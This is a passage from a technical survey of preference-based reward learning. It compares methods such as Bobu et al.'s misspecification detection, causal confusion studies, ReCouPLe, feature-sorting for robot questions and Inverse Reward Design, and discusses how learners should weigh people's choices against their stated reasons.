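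The feature formula already has this structure, because it treats a person's answer as an effect of the weights. The economists' model also uses many respondents to estimate how closely what people say is important matches what is important to them. A car company with thousands of passengers could do the same, and might find that the answer "speed" is weak evidence of what a passenger cares about and "gap" is strong evidence.

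Models of choices can also be wrong. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, criticise a common method for detecting ignored attributes from choices. The method allows each attribute's weight only two values, one of them zero. A person who cares slightly about an attribute fits neither value, so the model can represent weak interest as none. If such a model indicates that a person ignored an attribute they say mattered, the person may be right.

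### Noticing that nothing fits

Sometimes no set of weights explains what a person does, because the learner lacks the relevant feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give robots a way to notice this. Their method estimates the rationality coefficient together with the weights, whereas most methods fix it in advance. A high coefficient fits best when some set of weights explains the person's action well, and a coefficient near zero fits best for every set when none does. At zero, every set of weights makes the action equally probable, so the robot learns nothing from it and keeps its previous estimate.

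In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot's model included three features, which were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When people steered around the laptop, the robot assigned high confidence to the correct weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot assigned low confidence to every explanation because its model didn't include distance to the person.

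This method also fails when features are confounded. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to the laptop as the reason. The method can also wrongly flag a correct feature when the robot defines it differently from the person. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score to a path that dropped to the table at once. A single natural demonstration therefore looked erratic, though the robot identified the right feature after combining all 12 demonstrations.

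The robot has to interpret a push within moments. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed a known feature by the same amount. For example, pushing straight down efficiently brings the cup closer to the table. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, the drop was probably a side effect, so the robot lowers its confidence that the person meant to change the cup's distance from the table.

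In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot during household tasks. When they corrected a feature the robot lacked, estimating the coefficient led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of the two methods differed significantly on whether the robot made unwanted changes, but not on whether it completed the task or understood what they wanted. One would expect this, since a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

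The same idea works for feature answers. The passenger in the earlier example said "speed" five times and then chose the larger gap five times. If the learner initially considers it equally likely that the feature answers follow the formula with a coefficient of 1 or are random, the odds are 143 to 1 in favour of the cautious hypothesis, rather than even as before. This is because the simplest explanation is that a cautious passenger named features at random.

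But the learner reached this conclusion only because its model allowed for wrong answers and not for random choices. If the model allows for both, the odds return to even, because a hurried passenger who chose carelessly but explained their preferences accurately would fit the record just as well. The learner can calculate how strongly the answers and choices conflict, but someone has to decide whether it may treat the answers, the choices or both as unreliable.

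### Which should count, the choice or the reason?

Basu and colleagues write that what a robot optimises should be up to its user, not its designer. This doesn't settle what to do when the user's choices conflict with the reasons they give.

The case for choices starts from what a feature query asks. "What decided your preference?" is a factual question about a cause, and a learner can test the answer by varying the options. People often answer it with whatever sounds plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson found, and their words may not match the learner's features. A choice also forces people to accept the drawbacks of what they pick. It is easy to say that safety comes first, but a passenger who picks the safer drive also has to accept arriving later. (This argument is weaker for choices between simulated drives, since nobody actually arrives late.)

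People's reasons are worth considering because their choices can reflect influences they would disown. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right would not want an assistant that always buys the item on the right. The crowdworkers who missed more errors in assertive replies presumably did not want false information. More comparisons will not reveal such a bias, because the same bias shapes them. A reward function that favours the right-hand item would predict the shoppers' next choices better than one that ignores position. Muslimani and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, in which their coefficient could mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they truly believe.

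Reasons can also cover situations that no comparison included. A passenger who says "keep well away from cyclists" has told the car something useful even if none of the drives they compared involved a cyclist.

People may also endorse a standard they would hate to live with. A passenger who insists that only safety matters may be furious with a car that never overtakes. And if some influences on choice are biases, someone has to decide which ones. He and colleagues faced this problem when they used their explanations to repair reward models. They identified six patterns that seemed to raise scores without improving the replies, added one of these patterns to the worse reply in each pair, and retrained the models on those pairs. One model's score on a benchmark of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7, though retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2. The patterns included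 padding and overconfident wording, but also precise ranges of uncertainty, which many readers would welcome. A language model helped filter the list, and the people whose choices had trained the reward models had no say in what counted as a bias.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because what caused a choice can differ from what the passenger thinks should decide it. A passenger who says "Speed decided my choice" can be sincere and wrong, and choices that separate speed from the gap are better evidence on that point than the passenger's word. Past choices cannot refute "Speed should decide," because it states what the passenger wants from the car. A feature query covers only the cause, so the learner shouldn't read the answer as an endorsement, and it has to ask separately if it needs to know what should decide the choice.

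For example, a car might find that a passenger who talks about safety picks the faster drive in nine pairs out of ten, even when it passes close to a truck. The car could describe this pattern and ask whether it should drive that way. A yes would be weak evidence, because participants in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made. The car would do better to show some of the pairs again, point out the speed and the gap to other vehicles, and let the passenger choose again. If the passenger now picks the drive with the larger gap, the earlier choices were probably oversights, and the car can discount them. If the passenger still picks the faster drive and is content with it, what they said about safety was a poor guide to their weights.

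Some passengers will keep choosing the faster drive while saying they wish they wouldn't. Asking more questions cannot remove that conflict, because both the choices and the wish are real. Any weights the car uses will favour one over the other, so the passenger should at least know which.

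## How can a learner leave room for features nobody named?

A learner can test a named feature by varying it. A feature that nobody named still needs some weight in the reward function, even if that weight is zero. If the learner fixes the weight at zero, later choices cannot correct the omission.

Letting every unnamed feature take whatever weight fits the choices has the opposite drawback, because some features will fit by coincidence. Suppose a car measures 100 features that don't matter to the passenger, and each favours one drive or the other at random. After five comparisons, each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of having favoured the chosen drive every time, so about three of the 100 will look like perfect explanations. After 20 comparisons, the chance that any still does is about 1 in 10,000. More comparisons remove these coincidences, but they don't separate confounded features. If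 every large box in the training data is red, "red" will fit a million comparisons as well as "large" does.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this danger. *Causal confusion* means that a learner relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause of a preference. The researchers trained neural networks to score robot behaviour in three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. They generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so they could check the results against it.

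| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of a robot trained on the learned reward | Success of a robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots optimised the rewards they were given, but in all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good. In the feeding task, most training examples approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was associated with slightly better results in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any training example.

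In the reaching task, performance improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features removed. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which any correct reward would also use. So a learner given a perfect list of relevant features may still use them incorrectly.

Removing a relevant feature did far more damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and some on joint angles irrelevant to the task, so the robot spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited observations but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The two dangers are therefore connected, because leaving out a relevant feature can shift its weight onto irrelevant ones.

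### One extra feature for whatever is missing

A designer can let the system learn one extra feature alongside the named ones. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues started with four hand-written driving features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth that nobody had to name or demonstrate. A small neural network computes it from the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from another car. Training adjusts both the network and the feature weights to predict one person's choices.

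Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and select the networks. On 75 further comparisons, the extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. It also made the learned rewards more personal, producing different best drives for different drivers, whereas the four original features had produced almost the same one for every driver but one.

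This is encouraging because a network with about 600 adjustable numbers and only 70 answers to train on could easily have learned coincidences. But the researchers produced the test drives by optimising the four original features. As the feeding robot shows, a reward can predict choices between familiar options and still fail when a system optimises it. Katz and colleagues therefore also looked at the highest-scoring of 10,000 drives for each person. All were safe except one, which belonged to the driver for whom prediction accuracy had not improved. The four original features already predicted that driver's choices better than anyone else's, so the network may have had little left to learn except noise.

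The extra feature can represent only what its inputs measure. For one driver, it had the same value whether the driver was ahead of the other car or behind it, because the network received the distance between the cars but not the direction. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the distance was growing or shrinking, the network learned that this driver preferred to be in front.

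The extra feature also makes the other weights harder to interpret. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. A learner that compared such a driver's feature answers with the weights would overestimate how much heading mattered to that driver.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the learned part instead. The method takes a reward function written in advance, rescales it to a standard deviation of 1, and trains a network on comparisons to correct it by at most 1 point at each moment. Because the network can raise one moment by a point and lower another by the same amount, it can reverse any difference of less than two standard deviations. This loose limit fits the paper's finding that the method still worked with the meaning of the original reward reversed. A designer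 could build the fixed part from features that people named, but a correction this large would leave plenty of room for accidental correlations.

### Making the stated reason carry the preference

The methods of Katz and Cao learn the missing part from choices alone. ReCouPLe, the method Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses the person's stated reason to limit what everything else may explain.

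1. A language model turns the task ("pick up the larger cube") and the reason ("the cube is larger") into two lists of numbers, or vectors. Training does not change the language model.
2. A neural network turns each robot movement into a vector of the same length. The movement's reward is the product of this vector and the task vector, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
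3. The method splits the movement's vector into a part that points along the reason vector and a remainder at right angles to it. This splits the reward into a reason-aligned part and a remainder, which add up to the total.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the reason-aligned part predicts the person's choice by itself, using the same choice formula as the driving study.

Suppose the reason-aligned part of the reward is 3 for picking up a large red cube and 1 for picking up a small blue cube, and the remainder is 2 for both. The total rewards are 5 and 3, and the stated reason accounts for the whole difference. If the aligned parts were equal and the remainders differed, something other than the stated reason would explain the choice, and training would penalise this.

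#### Strict and looser versions

In the strict version, the remainder is not allowed to carry any preference. Training adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two options' remainders. The remainder can still be large if it is the same for both options, so it can represent what they have in common, such as the robot picking up a cube rather than pushing one.

The looser version only requires the reason to outweigh the rest of the reward. It applies the choice formula twice more, once to push the aligned difference above the difference in remainders, and once to make the total reward predict the choice. The table shows the resulting penalties in an invented case where the aligned part favours the chosen option by 2. It omits the multipliers that set how much each penalty counts in training.

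| How far the remainder favours the chosen option | Strict penalty | Looser penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.32 |

Under the looser version, when the aligned part favours the chosen option by 2 points, an unnamed feature that adds 1 point to the preference incurs a penalty of only about 0.11. If the aligned part favoured that option by 4 points, the penalty would fall to about 0.02. Unnamed features can therefore contribute with little penalty once the stated reason explains most of the choice.

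Both versions also cap the reason's share of the reward. For each movement, the method divides the size of the aligned part by the combined size of both parts and adds a penalty if the result exceeds a set fraction. Without the cap, the network could put the entire reward into the aligned part, leaving nothing to represent the rest of the task. The cap applies to each movement's reward, not to the difference between two movements' rewards. In the cube example, the aligned part explains the whole preference but makes up 60% of the large cube's reward and 33% of the small cube's.

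#### Swapping the colours and the background

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues confounded size with colour. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The simulated user always preferred the larger cube and gave size as the reason. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each learned reward still picked the right movement.

A second test used varied reasons, such as a firmer grip or getting closer to the goal. In one task, the preferred movements always had a blue background and the others a grey one, and a second task reversed this. The researchers again swapped the colours when testing the models. The results below come from models trained on two tasks, except in the column marked "one task".

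| Test | Choices only, one task | Choices only, both tasks | Reasons added without restricting the remainder | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube colours swapped, picking up | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Cube colours swapped, placing | 83.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Cube colours swapped, picking up, from camera images | 16.7% | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
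| Background swapped, pushing | 23.3% | 36.7% | – | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Background swapped, pushing past a wall | 11.3% | 22.7% | – | 76.0% | 90.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models that scored much lower were following the colour. An adaptation of the method by Peng and colleagues added reasons without restricting the remainder. Its results show that collecting reasons is not enough, because the learner also has to stop other features from explaining the same choice.

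The strict version did better when one reason explained every choice, and the looser one did better when the reasons varied. Its advantage was less consistent with four tasks. On one of them, pulling a cube, the strict version scored 86.0%, while the model that learned from choices alone scored 90.7%.

The reason alone could not have separated size from colour. The language model receives no data about the cubes, so nothing in its vector for "larger" identifies which measurement is size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could fit the data by mapping redness to the direction of the reason vector. Training on several tasks prevents this, because the same reason accompanies a preference for red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another. A person's reason is therefore most useful when the learner has been trained on it in situations where the confounded features do not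 always occur together.

When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the remainder, average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks, and from 87.8% to 74.5% with four. Removing the cap as well made almost no further difference with two tasks (72.7%) and lowered accuracy slightly with four (73.0%). They credit both components, but they did not remove the cap alone, so these results mainly support the penalty.

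The method also worked when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. The strict version then scored 78.3% for picking up and 94.0% for placing, compared with 82.0% and 94.0% when every comparison came with a reason. But the reason in this test was always the same sentence, so most copies added little. People who give a different reason each time would probably have to explain more of their choices.

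#### Reasons that came from the right answer

A simulated user supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it always gave the true cause. In the tasks with varied reasons, the software calculated how much each part of the true reward favoured the chosen movement, then picked a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. This method resembles the feature formula from the driving study but also accounts for direction. The simulated user sometimes named a lesser cause, but it did not tend to name whatever was most noticeable.

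Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons real people give may be unreliable. The strict version seems especially vulnerable to unreliable reasons. Suppose a person prefers the large red cube for its size but always says "because it is red". Training would then make redness explain the choice and penalise any difference in the remainder, where size would otherwise count. The looser version would let size keep some influence, but would still push it below the influence of redness.

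### Sorting the unnamed features

ReCouPLe treats every feature outside the stated reason the same way. A learner with other evidence about the person can be more selective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a person's demonstrations to work out which features the person taught well.

Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person ignored a feature because they don't care about it or because they were busy with something else. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. In one model, the demonstrations depend on each feature's weight multiplied by a coefficient for how consistently the person attended to it. A weight of 2 with an attention coefficient of 0 and a weight of 0 with a coefficient of 1 both give a product of 0, so they predict the same movements.

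The robot can at least identify the features that raise this question by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Features the person controlled carefully vary less than neglected ones. To judge how much variation indicates neglect, the researchers compare the person's demonstrations with those of simulated robots that optimise each feature and others that ignore it. Neglected and irrelevant features look alike in this test, so the researchers also ask a language model which features matter for the task.

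In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the results to set the robot's starting beliefs about each weight.

- For well-taught features, the robot keeps the estimate from the demonstrations, along with its uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and starts with no preference for one weight over another.
- For irrelevant features, it starts with a weight near zero. The researchers ask the language model about each feature ten times, and the more often it answers "irrelevant", the more tightly they hold the weight to zero.

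The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. Like the driving system, it picks the most informative pair. It mostly asks about the neglected features because it is most uncertain about those. It can also tell the person which features to focus on, as in the instructions described earlier.

In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, these starting beliefs improved the robot's performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with beliefs taken directly from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%. Holding only the irrelevant features near zero helped less, which suggests much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates of the neglected ones.

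The 12 participants in the user study tried the new starting beliefs and the instructions separately and together. Each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the combination worked best. The instructions also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the workload participants reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not reliably prefer having the instructions.

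#### When the sorting is wrong

In the user study, the robot had the correct sorting of features, but the simulations included one kind of error, in which the robot classified a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discarded a good estimate and performed worse until the person's answers replaced the lost information.

Classifying a neglected feature as irrelevant is likely to do more harm when the robot tells people to concentrate on other features. The robot's formula then treats their answers as if they had ignored the neglected feature, so those answers cannot directly change the feature's weight. Without such instructions, enough comparisons could still move the weight away from zero.

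The researchers' prompt makes this error more likely for people with unusual preferences. They ask the language model what "a typical human" would consider necessary, and tell it to label a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. In one simulated kitchen, the robot carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and a banana, and the researchers treat the banana as a distraction. Someone who doesn't want a dirty utensil passing over their fruit would have trouble teaching this robot to avoid the banana.

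The robot may also mistake a neglected feature for a well-taught one, because a feature can vary little either when the person controlled it or when nothing in the demonstrations would have made it vary. After such a mistake, the robot would keep a meaningless estimate of the feature and ask few questions about it. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that sorting errors carry over into the robot's beliefs, and suggest revising the sorting as answers arrive.

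### Features that never came up

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses features that were absent when a designer wrote the reward function. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it. A robot that follows the function as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

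The researchers instead treat the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. They assume she is likely to write a function that produces good behaviour in the setting she has in mind:

P(Alice writes reward function r, if her true weights are w) is proportional to exp(b · w · f(r))

Here f(r) lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter if it followed r in Alice's setting, and b is a rationality coefficient. That setting has no lava, so the lava entry of f(r) is zero for every function she might have written. Because the formula multiplies the lava weight by that zero, the robot learns from what she wrote that she prefers dirt to grass, but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

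This uncertainty helps only if the robot accounts for it when planning. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step. A short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible lava weights.

| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
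| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the short route over the lava, just as it would if it were certain lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which keeps it off the lava.

The same method gives some protection against confounded features. In another test, two sensors always gave the same readings of the terrain in Alice's setting, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's function relied on one sensor, but a function that relied on the other would have worked equally well, so the robot treated both functions as possible. It went to a place that both sensors identified as the target. The feeding robot, by contrast, committed to one of two explanations that fitted its data.

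The robot also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements. It did less well when software classified every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target before scoring it. Inferring Alice's wishes was harder in that case because the robot had to work from behaviour planned on the classified terrain.

The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids new things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes a good approximation of the true one.

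Asking a question can resolve the uncertainty without the loss. Mindermann and colleagues apply this to the flight-shopping assistant whose designer forgot about overnight flights. The assistant asks her to choose between two simplified reward functions that ignore stopovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would normally want neither, since a better flight is available, but choosing the second shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five questions, each a small choice between reward functions, led to better decisions than the original method, even when the questions were chosen at random.

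### What each method assumes about silence

The methods start from different ways a feature can go unnamed. A passenger may leave it out of an explanation, fail to control it in a demonstration, or never encounter it. The table shows how each method treats the gap between cars when the passenger has said nothing about it.

| Method | What silence about the gap means | What the learner assumes | What could correct a mistake |
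|---|---|---|---|
| ReCouPLe, strict | The stated reason was something else | The gap did not affect this choice | A different reason for another choice |
| ReCouPLe, looser | The stated reason was something else | The gap affected this choice less than the stated reason did | A different reason, or choices the stated reason cannot explain |
| Merker and colleagues | The gap varied widely between demonstrations | The passenger may or may not care about it, unless the language model judges it irrelevant | Answers to questions about the gap |
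| Katz and colleagues | The gap was not among the hand-written features | Nothing, so the gap gets whatever influence fits the choices | Choices between drives where the gap and other features vary separately |
| Inverse Reward Design | The gap never varied in the designer's setting | Any weight is still possible | A follow-up question |

The strict version of ReCouPLe comes closest to Peng and colleagues' rule that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to the choice. That assumption works well when people reliably name the decisive feature, but poorly for a cautious passenger who says "speed" out of habit. Katz and colleagues' method doesn't use stated reasons, so that habit doesn't affect it. But it also can't use the explanation of a passenger who correctly says "gap" after a series of drives in which gap and speed always rose together.

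Merker and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make weaker assumptions, but a robot that treats several weights as possible must then ask more questions or accept a worse route to be safe. In a car with hundreds of features, most of which never came up, asking about each would exhaust the passenger, and avoiding all of them might keep the car from moving at all.

None of these methods can give weight to something the learner doesn't measure in any form. The lava robot had no lava detector, but lava did change its raw measurements.
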